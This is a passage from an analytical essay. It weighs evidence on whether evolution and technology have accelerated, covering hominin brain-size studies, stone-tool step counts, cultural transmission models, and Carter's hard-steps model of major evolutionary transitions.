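(1 + 0.28 × 0.00006)^11,110 ≈ 1.2

Steady selection should have enlarged brains by about 20% in each interval. Brains grew less than that within lineages in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came and went too quickly for the fossils to show the separate episodes. The leading evidence for gradual growth therefore also suggests that growth was intermittent over shorter periods.

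### The evidence that growth accelerated

Püschel and colleagues also report that brains grew faster in later species. The increase over time was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus* and steeper in *Homo heidelbergensis*, *Homo sapiens* and especially Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' growth rate and how recently it lived is 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew even faster than the pattern predicts. This is close to what premise 1 requires, and is the strongest evidence for that premise in the hominin record.

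The acceleration model behind this claim has the worst deviance information criterion (DIC) score of the paper's four main models. DIC combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, and lower is better. The acceleration model scores −888, while the other three score between −939 and −954.

The acceleration model differs from the other three in more than one respect, so that gap doesn't rule out a speed-up. The other three let every species have its own growth rate, while the acceleration model ties growth rates to the average age of the species by a single formula. Its poor score therefore shows that species differed in ways that a regular speed-up can't capture. Testing for a speed-up would require two models that both let species vary, only one of which includes acceleration, and the four main models don't contain such a pair.

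The lack of a separate growth rate for each species also weakens the finding that brains grew faster in later species. There are few species to compare, but a model without separate rates can count each of the 285 skulls as independent evidence, which makes a chance pattern look more significant than it is. In any case, only a few species have more than ten skulls.

Body size is another weak point. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from estimates for the same species, taking date and region into account for the better-known species. Random masses would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species. If a species' bodies got larger over time, some of the apparent growth in relative brain size could be due to larger bodies. They point out that brain and body size are only weakly linked within living primate species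 too, even in very large samples, so I doubt this problem explains the whole result.

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For each hominin, they predicted the brain volume of a typical primate with the same body mass, and measured how far the actual volume exceeded the prediction. For *Homo sapiens*, the prediction is about 438 ml, and the average in their data is 1,478 ml. They then compared four models of how this excess grew after the split from chimpanzees, using AICc, a score that also rewards fit and penalizes complexity. Lower scores are better.

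| Model | AICc |
|---|---|
| Upward trend, accelerating | −23.38 |
| No trend, accelerating | −21.93 |
| Upward trend, steady pace | −17.56 |
| No trend, steady pace | −14.58 |

The best-supported model leads the second-best by only about 1.5 units, or roughly 2 to 1 in relative support. Change speeds up in both models, so the narrow margin only makes it uncertain whether that change had a consistent direction. The best model with a steady pace is almost 6 units behind the top model, or about 18 to 1. With average values for just nine species, this is only suggestive evidence of acceleration.

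It may also be evidence of a single change of pace. In the winning model, a parameter called δ sets the strength of the acceleration, with 1 meaning a constant pace. Miller and colleagues estimated δ at 8.36, which puts more than 90% of the expected evolutionary change (measured as variance) in the last 2 million of the 7.4 million years since the split. One speed-up about two million years ago would produce much the same result, and none of the four models allows for one.

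Both analyses that found acceleration cover about the last seven million years, including the long period of slow growth. The analyses by Gingerich and by Du and colleagues start 3.2 million years ago and leave out most of that period.

The other major difference is body size. Gingerich and Du and colleagues use brain volume alone, while Püschel and colleagues and Miller and colleagues adjust for body mass. The averages in Miller and colleagues' data show how much this changes:

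| Step | Growth in brain volume | Growth relative to expected volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus africanus* to *Homo erectus* | 109% | 40% |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 53% | 53% |

Between *Australopithecus africanus* and *Homo erectus*, female body mass nearly doubled, from 30 to 57 kg, so correcting for body size removes much of the early brain growth. It leaves the later growth unchanged, because *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* have the same body mass in the data. A larger share of the corrected growth is therefore recent, which makes the data more likely to show acceleration.

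Neither measure is a neutral choice. Absolute brain size predicts test results better than EQ across living primates, which favors a weaker correction for body size. With the 0.27 power from *A farewell to EQ*, the early step is about 76%, again larger than the later one. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) extend the curved relation they proposed earlier for mammals to nearly all the animals they examined, across 4,679 species. A straight-line correction may therefore also be inaccurate. For hominins of 30 to 65 kg, though, the curve probably matters less than whether one corrects for body size at all.

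### Why recent change looks faster

Evolution appears faster when researchers measure it over shorter intervals, and the difference is extreme in Gingerich's skull data. He expresses rates in standard deviations per generation, where one standard deviation is about 10% of brain size. Over the whole 3.2 million years, brains grew by 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. When he compared all the dated samples with one another and extrapolated to a single generation, he got a rate of 0.15, more than a thousand times faster.

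Both figures come from the same fossils. If brains had grown by 0.15 standard deviations in each of the 127,600 generations, they would have grown by about 19,000 standard deviations, but they grew by about 13. Even if each generation's change had been equally likely to go up or down, the typical net change would have been about 54 standard deviations (0.15 × √127,600). The fast short-term changes must mostly have canceled out, or they were not really evolution.

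*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* gives a second reason for this effect, besides reversals averaging out over long intervals. A rate is a change divided by a time, so dividing by a shorter time gives a larger rate. Luke Harmon and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2021 and found the same pattern in rates of molecular change, trait change and the formation of new species.

O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that much of the apparent increase in rates over shorter intervals is a statistical artifact. Some of the error in a measured difference doesn't depend on the time between measurements. Two skulls from the same village and year will differ in volume, and different researchers may measure the same damaged skull differently. Dividing this fixed error by time produces a hyperbola, so the calculated rate rises steeply as the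 interval shrinks. The pattern appeared even when they shuffled the amounts of change at random.

Suppose brains always grew at Gingerich's long-run rate of 0.416 log units per million years, and individuals from the same time varied by 10%. Two skulls would then typically differ by about 0.14 log units by chance alone.

| Time between two skulls | Real growth (log units) | Chance difference | Apparent rate per million years |
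|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.416 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 years | 0.042 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 years | 0.004 | 0.14 | 14 |

(The apparent rate is the square root of growth squared plus chance variation squared, divided by the elapsed time.) Ancient hominin skulls are often hundreds of thousands of years apart, while recent ones can be a few centuries apart. Someone who compared consecutive skulls across the whole record would find that evolution had sped up more than thirtyfold, even if the real rate had never changed. A forecaster who compares a rate for the early australopiths with a rate for the last 10,000 years is making this mistake.

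Fitting a line through many skulls, as Püschel and colleagues did, is much safer, because upward and downward errors tend to cancel. But errors in the dates still make the slope too shallow. By Gingerich's figures, these errors are usually 5 to 8% of the age, which is 125,000 to 200,000 years for a skull 2.5 million years old and 10,000 to 16,000 years for one 200,000 years old. They have probably flattened the slopes of the older species more, which would exaggerate the acceleration. No one seems to have measured by how much.

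Intermittent growth causes a similar problem even without errors. If Gingerich's phases are right, a long early interval contains both stasis and growth, while a short recent one can fall entirely within a burst. The recent interval will then have a higher average rate even if the two bursts were equally fast.

### *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*

Two late species were exceptions to the overall growth in brain size. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 560 ml. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores around 100,000 years ago, and its one measured braincase held 426 ml, slightly less than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis* three million years earlier.

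Tattersall and colleagues don't accept either lineage as a member of *Homo*, and think both probably kept the small brains of their ancestors, which would make them examples of very long stasis. If *Homo floresiensis* instead descended from something like *Homo erectus*, its brain shrank by more than half. Neither history suggests that hominins in general were under growing pressure to become more intelligent.

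These species also complicate McShea's test for a drive, which is whether the minimum rises along with the maximum. The maximum hominin brain size more than tripled, but the smallest hominin brains 100,000 years ago were no larger than an ordinary australopith's. The minimum rose only when these species died out, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their brains.

Gingerich plots both species but leaves them out of his analysis because he is studying the broad lineage that led to modern humans. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it exposes his series to the bias that comes from choosing a lineage for its large brain. Miller and colleagues' table of hominins also omits both species. Püschel and colleagues included them and found that they made no substantial difference to the growth within species, which counts in favor of that result.

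### Have human brains shrunk?

People of the late Ice Age have the largest average brain size in the first table, and today's average is 11% smaller. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that this decline began only about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that large brains, which use a lot of energy, became less necessary because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored by the group. They compared this with ants, whose brain sizes also vary with the complexity of their societies.

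Villmoare and Grabowski replied that the data couldn't support this. Of the 987 skulls in the study, 578 dated from the final 100 years, and only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming and cities arose at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls by century, they found no significant trend over the last 30,000 or 300,000 years, and no change 3,000 years ago.

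DeSilva's group answered in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also compared early and modern brains directly. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago average 1,458 ml, while averages for modern people in the sources Villmoare and Grabowski cited run from 1,308 to 1,392 ml. Since the 1930s, researchers have reported a decline, including one who assembled more than 14,000 skulls.

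I think DeSilva's group is right that brains shrank. Even the highest of those modern averages is 66 ml below the Ice Age figure, and failing to find a trend in sparse data is weak evidence that none exists. But I think Villmoare and Grabowski are right to doubt the date, because 23 scattered skulls are too few to show when the shrinking started. Some of the decline may reflect smaller bodies, which became common over the same period.

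The two sides agree that *Homo sapiens* shows no upward or downward trend in brain volume between 300,000 years ago and the end of the Ice Age. Püschel and colleagues, however, name *Homo sapiens* among the later species whose brains grew fastest. They used a different set of skulls and corrected for body size, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the apparent acceleration depends partly on a disputed finding about *Homo sapiens*.

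Farming, cities and industry all appeared after the Ice Age, when brains were shrinking or at best staying the same size. A further increase in brain size therefore can't explain why recent history moved so fast.

### How unusual was the hominin trend?

Sustained growth of this kind is rare in the fossil record. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite paleontologist Gene Hunt's study of 251 series of measurements from 53 fossil lineages. Directional change best described only 5% of the series, and more sensitive methods later raised the figure to 13%. Both figures may be too high, because paleontologists prefer to study lineages that already seem to be changing.

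Hunt suggested that directional episodes are either infrequent or too short to see, lasting less than about 10,000 years. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that the hominin trend lasted more than a hundred times as long, and they regard this duration as what needs explaining, though they accept that the trend was uneven. A weak but persistent upward bias would look like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. Gingerich found roughly this pattern when he changed the width of his bins.

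If Hunt's figures are representative, a forecaster who starts from the human lineage has picked one of the few with a long directional trend.

The cause of the trend is also unsettled. Püschel and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both say that acceleration would fit a feedback between larger brains and culture, language or social competition. Premise 2 needs such a cause, but their models describe the pace of growth without testing what produced it. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brain size increases because it is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, which selection does favor. The link arises when individuals face a challenging environment and,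 apparently, have cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up over generations). Culture could therefore have contributed to larger brains even if larger brains were never directly an advantage.

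## Did technology speed up when brains grew?

If culture helped to enlarge hominin brains, or if larger brains sped up culture, tools should have improved faster around the times when brains grew. Researchers can check this using stone tools, which survive from the whole period. The oldest known flaked tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, so toolmaking began more than a million years before brains started to grow, about 2 million years ago.

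### Counting the steps

Archaeologists used to judge the complexity of tools mostly by intuition. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* proposes counting "procedural units", which are manufacturing steps that differ from one another and each contribute something distinct to the finished tool.

Paige and Perreault (2024) applied this method to the whole archaeological record in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. Their dataset covers 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. For comparison, they also counted the steps in chimpanzee tools, the work of inexperienced human toolmakers, and randomly flaked stones.

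Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier dissertation, describes the random flaking. The experimenters picked a suitable spot on a stone at random, struck off a flake, and repeated this with no plan for the result. They still ended up with handaxes, and with cores that looked as if someone had carefully prepared them. Paige's counts include:

| Technology | Steps |
|---|---|
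| Chimpanzees cracking nuts | 2 |
| Flakes from Gona, Ethiopia, 2.6 million years ago | 3 |
| Longest sequence from random flaking | 5 |
| Chimpanzee probes for catching termites | 6 |
| Prepared cores from Nyabusosi, Uganda, 1.8 million years ago | 7 |
| Handaxes from Boxgrove, England, 500,000 years ago | 9 |
| Blades from Finland, 10,000 years ago | 19 |

In the 2024 data, toolmaking took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, no more than in the comparison cases. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that it then took four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins came to depend on cumulative culture around 600,000 years ago, with methods too complex for one individual to invent.

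Two years earlier, Paige had put the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago, when tools took seven steps to make, one more than the six counted for chimpanzees' termite probes. But that count combines every step researchers saw in one group of chimpanzees, even if no single chimpanzee took them all. Changing the baseline by one step can move the date by more than a million years. The later rise is more secure, because tools with 9 to 15 steps are well above every baseline.

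### Too few early sites

Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's dissertation are older than 770,000 years. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence, so the longest known sequence could get longer over time just because more sites survive from recent periods.

Paige tested for this with a model in which the pace of new records changed only once. Using the original data, he estimated that the change came between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. When he cut the recent sites to about three, to match the sparse early record, the range widened to nearly the whole 3.3 million years, although dates within the last million still fitted best. So few sites were unlikely to give a precise date. The model also can't distinguish a single speed-up from continuing acceleration, because it allows only one change.

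The median is a better guide because adding sites doesn't systematically raise it. It was 5 steps before 770,000 years ago, 10 from then until the end of the Ice Age, and 11.5 since. This looks more like a single large rise than acceleration.

Paige also counted how many of 21 kinds of tools and cores appeared in each of 1,195 assemblages (collections of artifacts from one site or layer). The highest count was 17, in an assemblage from Twin Rivers in Zambia that is about 200,000 years old. No assemblage from the last 12,000 years had more than 16. On this measure, he could not rule out a fairly steady pace throughout.

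The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi points out in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that wood, rope and nets rarely survive, and suggests that cumulative culture in such materials could be older than the stone evidence. Paige notes that the earliest wooden spears come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, and that similar sites of that age probably don't exist in Africa.

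Poor preservation does not explain every late increase, though. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) cites a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, which found that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real. The paper also cites a study of living African foragers who leave few lasting traces of their symbolic culture, so the lack of such objects at older sites is weak evidence that people had no symbols.

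### Other measures of stone technology

Another way to compare tools is by how much cutting edge a toolmaker gets from each gram of stone. In *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, Muller and Clarkson (2016) compared eight methods, from smashing a stone on an anvil to pressing off thin blades. They found gradual improvement over the long run, with one transition more important than the rest.

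Ben‐Dor and Barkai compare this measure with others. Cutting edge per gram rose sharply between the earliest stone industries and the Middle Paleolithic, the period of the Neanderthals, and did not increase significantly afterwards. That may be true overall, but there is at least one regional exception. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* found a major change in southern Jordan only after the Upper Paleolithic had begun.

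Tools also got smaller. Across 111 assemblages from the last few hundred thousand years, blades became narrower and thinner, which made them easier to attach to handles and shafts. Ben-Dor and Barkai caution that the data show the direction of change but not how it unfolded, because they rank the assemblages by period without giving each a calendar date.

The distance people carried stone changed the most. The maximum rose roughly a hundredfold, from local distances in the earliest stone tool industries to several hundred kilometers at the height of the last Ice Age. But Ben-Dor and Barkai took the longest distance from each of six studies of different places and periods. They warn that the result is not a proper time series, so it can't be used to test whether the growth was steady, stepwise or accelerating. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of stones studied, and a stone found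 far from its source may have been passed along by many people.

No single measure tracks technology across the whole period, and Ben-Dor and Barkai think this reflects real shifts in what toolmakers were improving. They may be right, but switching measures creates a problem for premise 1. Someone who follows cutting edge while it is rising, then counts steps, and then turns to art and farming will always be looking at whatever is changing fastest, and the milestone lists have the same flaw.

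### Comparing tools with skulls

The table sets the step counts beside the phases of brain growth that Gingerich found.

| Million years ago | Brain size | Steps in toolmaking |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 | Little change | 2–4 |
| 2.0–1.5 | Growth | Up to 7 |
| 1.5–0.7 | Little change | Up to 7 |
| 0.7–0.01 | Growth | Up to 15 |
| Since 0.01 | Level or shrinking | Up to 19 |

The main rise in tool complexity came about 1.4 million years after brains started growing, but almost immediately after the second burst of growth began. The smaller rise 1.8 million years ago falls within the first burst. So there may have been two periods in which brains and tools changed together, rather than one long lag. The match could also be a coincidence, because there are only a dozen early toolmaking sequences and the boundaries between the phases are blurred.

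The later changes are harder to connect with brain size, which probably rose little within *Homo sapiens*. The oldest known pictures of animals are only about 50,000 years old, and farming is more recent. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, made tools in 9 to 13 steps, which is within the range of 7 to 15 for *Homo sapiens* before farming.

### Cumulative culture and population size

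Cumulative culture could speed up technology without any change in brains, because each generation starts with more to build on. Researchers disagree about when cumulative culture began. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have worked out the earliest toolmaking methods for themselves. Others may have prompted them to try, or shown them where to find stone, without teaching them the technique. Individual invention is plausible because random flaking has produced handaxes.

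Colagè and d'Errico judged what kind of teaching each of 103 cultural traits from the Old Stone Age would need to survive from one generation to the next. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. The first date fits Paige and Perreault's, but Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that their method depends heavily on modern archaeologists' sense of what is hard to learn.

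Population size may matter as much as teaching. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. With N learners:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β how much the copies vary. If α is 7 times β, the group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill, with α at 9 times β, it needs about 4,500. Contact between groups helps because it gives learners more people to copy from.

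Skill growth can accelerate in this model. If the population grows exponentially, the logarithm of its size (ln N) rises steadily, so skill increases more with each generation. Better tools could also feed more people, who would then improve the tools further.

Henrich used the model to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them, and that people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents rather than from the best expert. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that some recent experiments on group size test whether a group can maintain a complex technology, not whether it will develop a more complex one. It also argues that no existing dataset is good enough to test whether technology generally becomes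 more complex.

Henrich's model gives a plausible reason for culture to speed up, but the evidence that population growth was the actual cause is weak. Estimates of Stone Age populations are too rough to show whether populations grew before tools improved.

### How much faster does culture change?

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human technology with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The technological rates cover measurements such as the width of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the length of houses.

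A simple comparison of averages would be misleading, because rates look faster over short intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line for each group relating the rate to the length of the interval, and compared the lines at the same length:

| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Over a thousand years, culture changes almost six times as fast on a logarithmic scale. It is also faster when rates are measured per generation instead of per year, counting a human generation as 20 years. The real gap may be larger still, because archaeologists who see a style of pottery change very quickly may think that new people have arrived and leave the case out.

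By Perreault's equations, an interval ten times as long contains only about 2.5 times as much cultural change and about 1.6 times as much biological change. His statement that cultural change accumulates "at an increasingly faster rate with time" is therefore true relative to biological change, but it doesn't mean that culture accelerates.

These rates also measure change in either direction rather than improvement, so a pot becoming thinner counts the same as one becoming thicker. None of the cultural series goes back to early hominins. The study is good evidence that technology can change faster than bodies do, but not that the pace of technological change kept rising. Perreault attributes at least part of culture's apparent recent speed-up to the same interval effect.

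### Brains, culture or both?

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how brains and culture could have driven each other. Better tools gave hominins richer food, which helped fuel larger brains, and larger brains in turn allowed more complex ways of finding food. Learning to make tools can also change the brain directly. In one experiment Key describes, modern people training as toolmakers showed structural changes in the connections between two brain regions.

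A loop like this is plausible for the period when brains were growing, and it would explain why brains and tool complexity may have risen together twice. But Key stresses that we often can't tell which came first, and that some proposed loops still rest on conjecture. The loop also can't explain why tools or brains would stay the same for most of a million years, unless something interrupted it.

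Sudden cultural change doesn't require a change in brains either. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a model in which culture alters the conditions of its own evolution, so that long periods of little change can end in bursts of invention. For example, a better way of storing food might support a larger population with more potential inventors. The model fits the last 50,000 years better than brain growth does, but its ability to produce bursts doesn't show that the real ones happened for that reason.

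The recent speed-up therefore came mainly from culture. Large brains were probably necessary for it, and brain size and culture may well have driven each other until about 300,000 years ago, but brain size did not determine how fast technology advanced afterwards. This supports premise 2, because people still accumulate knowledge and build on it. It also makes the relevant history much shorter. If cumulative culture is the cause and began around 600,000 years ago, the trend that AI might continue covers less than 0.02% of the time since life began.

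## What does the timing of the major evolutionary transitions show?

Cumulative culture covers only a very small, recent part of life's history. For the billions of years before it, the main alternative to steady acceleration is that life went through a few rare reorganizations, such as the first complex cells or the first animal bodies. Biologists call these major transitions. Each one changed what could evolve next, but that alone is no reason to expect the next one sooner.

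The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the best-known list of major transitions in 1995. They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these changes, units that had reproduced alone became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The complex (eukaryotic) cell, for example, probably began as a partnership between a bacterium and another kind of single-celled microbe.

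| Before | After | Earliest good evidence (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules grouped in compartments | Before 3,500 |
| Separate genes | Genes linked in chromosomes | Before 3,500 |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes, protein enzymes | Before 3,500 |
| Simple cells | Complex cells | 1,650 |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | 1,050 |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | About 570 for animals |
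| Solitary individuals | Colonies with sterile castes | About 100 |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Unknown; *Homo sapiens* 0.3 |

The last few gaps in the table shrink, from 600 million years to about 480, 470 and 100 million, but the earlier ones don't fit this pattern. According to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022), the first three transitions all came within a few hundred million years, and the fourth took almost 2 billion years more.

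The list also mixes different kinds of event. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that language doesn't fit the pattern of independent units merging into a larger one, since people still reproduce as individuals. Later biologists narrowed the definition of a major transition to the appearance of a new kind of individual made from formerly separate ones. That definition removes language and adds naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, which played no part in human origins. It also leaves out oxygen-producing photosynthesis, without which humans could not exist. Studying the steps that led to human intelligence therefore requires a different list.

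### Transitions in nervous systems

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, apply the idea to brains. They count something as a transition if it changes the structure of nervous systems in a way that alters which abilities can evolve afterwards. They concentrate on how information flows, and propose five types of architecture:

| Type | Example | Flow of information | What it allows |
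|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra | Local exchanges across a nerve net | Habituation, simple associations |
| Centralized | Flatworm | Mostly one way, from senses through brain to body | Combining senses, generalizing |
| Recurrent | Insects | Output loops back to earlier stages | Working memory, selective attention |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several interacting loops run in parallel | Refining skills through practice |
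| Reflective | Humans | The brain can alter its own flow of information | Changing how it tackles a task |

Earlier lists mostly named abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished creatures that adapt only by natural selection, creatures that learn by reward, creatures that test actions in an internal model, and creatures that use language and culture. Other researchers single out language or the ability to share a goal. Barron and colleagues object that such lists favor whatever seems impressive to humans. They also argue that defining transitions by new abilities creates a dilemma. If a new ability was useful at once, ordinary selection explains it and it needn't be called a transition. If it only helped distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection can't favor a trait for benefits that come later. Structural changes avoid the dilemma because selection could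 have favored them for mundane reasons, such as efficiency, and the new abilities could have come later.

Even a structural list has no agreed starting point. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) adds a "transition zero", in which animal cells coordinated their behavior before neurons existed.

These transitions are hard to date because brains rarely fossilize. But arthropods and early vertebrates appear among Cambrian fossils. If their brains were already organized like those of their living relatives, the first four transitions took perhaps 100 million years and the fifth took another 500 million. That would be a slowdown, though laminated brains may be younger than the first vertebrates, and octopuses certainly evolved theirs later.

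### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a more precise model in 1983. He started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime, although the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to how long a star lasts. Without such a connection, we would expect intelligence to typically take either far less time than a star lasts or far more. If it took far less, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically takes far more, so most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

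This reasoning relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers have anyone to study their history. Carter suggested that intelligence needs one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The model predicts the spacing of these steps without information about how hard they are.

Suppose n steps must happen in order within a time T. Step i has a constant chance λᵢ per year, so small that λᵢT is far below 1. The probability density for the steps occurring at times t₁, t₂ and so on is

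λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂ − t₁)) × … ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ

Each exponential is close to 1 because its exponent is close to 0. The right-hand side doesn't contain the times. So among the planets where every step finishes before T, all sets of dates are equally likely, as if someone had thrown n darts at random onto a line of length T and numbered them from left to right.

The darts divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one before the first dart and the one after the last. To see that these have the same average length, imagine throwing n + 1 darts at a circle of circumference T and cutting the circle at one of them. The arcs are interchangeable, so:

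average gap = T/(n + 1)

Step r therefore comes at rT/(n + 1) on average. With five steps and 6 billion years, the steps come on average after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years, leaving another billion before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

The difficulty of the steps affects only the fraction of planets that succeed, λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. If two steps have expected times of 100 billion and 10 trillion years, both would happen on about 1 in 56,000 planets that are habitable for 6 billion years. On those planets, the harder step would take no longer, on average, than the easier one.

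Under the model, the steps are evenly spaced on average, with no acceleration, but the gaps on any one planet can vary widely. In the five-step example, the shortest of the six gaps averages 170 million years and the longest 2.45 billion. The steps on a particular planet could bunch toward the end by chance, but are just as likely to bunch toward the beginning.

### Comparing the model with Earth

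The estimated number of steps depends on how long Earth will remain habitable, because the time left should also be about T/(n + 1). Times in the table start from Earth's formation 4.6 billion years ago.

| Years left for complex life | T (billion years) | Steps implied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion, as Carter assumed in 1983 | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.9 billion | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Mills and colleagues cite forecasts that Earth will remain habitable for another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, so the choice of climate model alone can roughly double the estimated number of steps. Even with a fixed forecast, the range is wide. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites one researcher who found that four steps fit best and another who could not rule out twelve.

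In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) assumes that Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. He settles on six steps if life began on Mars and reached Earth on meteorites, or five if it began on Earth. The five-step version treats the origin of life as easy and measures time from about 4 billion years ago. The expected dates below are averages from the formula.

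| Step | Carter's date (billion years ago) | Expected, six steps | Expected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Too early to date | 3.8 | Not a hard step |
| Photosynthesizing bacteria | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Complex cells | 1.8–2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sex | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Large animals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Civilization | 0 | 0.2 from now | 0.2 from now |

The match is a weak test of the model because the predicted dates are imprecise. In the six-step version, the predicted date of the second step has a standard deviation of about 0.9 billion years. Firm evidence of oxygen-producing photosynthesis goes back only to the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, no later than 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. Carter's second step could be dated more than a billion years later and still fall within one standard deviation of the prediction.

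Mills and colleagues find a similar regularity in the five steps that appear most often in published lists: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is two to three times the shortest. Gaps this even would be rare under Carter's model of random hard steps, in which the longest of four gaps is at most three times the shortest about 10% of the time, and at most twice the shortest 3% of the time. Some of the regularity may come from how people choose the steps, since Robin Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson both proposed even spacing as a way to judge candidates.

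These five steps give little support to premise 1. With rounded dates of 3.5, 2.3, 1.65 and 0.57 billion years ago, followed by *Homo sapiens*, the gaps are about 1.2, 0.65, 1.1 and 0.57 billion years. If we instead date complex cells to about 1.05 billion years ago, the age of the oldest fossils that clearly belong to the living group, the first two gaps are around 1.2 billion years and the last two around half a billion. That looks a little more like a speed-up, but it depends on one disputed date.

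The steps also don't follow the pattern in the milestone charts, where each event's age is a roughly constant fraction of the age of the one before. The first three steps are 1.5, 1.4 and 2.9 times as old as the steps that followed them, and animals are almost 2,000 times as old as *Homo sapiens*.

### How hard were the steps?

Carter assumed how difficult the steps were and estimated their number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead assume the number and use Bayes's rule to estimate how long each step would take on a typical planet. In their main calculation, they assume that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years. They date life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and intelligence to the present.

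Before using the dates, the analysis gives equal probability to every tenfold range of expected times, from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years (roughly the time bacteria take to divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years. It then calculates how probable the actual dates are for each combination of expected times. To correct for the selection effect, it divides that probability by the chance that all the steps finish while Earth is habitable.

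The table gives estimates of the probability that a planet like Earth has at least a given chance of producing intelligence, before and after accounting for the dates.

| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 94% → 68% |
| Also complex cells | 27% → 0.2% | 84% → 30% |
| Also sex | 18% → 0.03% | 71% → 11% |

They estimate that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so the four-step version makes it likely that we are alone in it.

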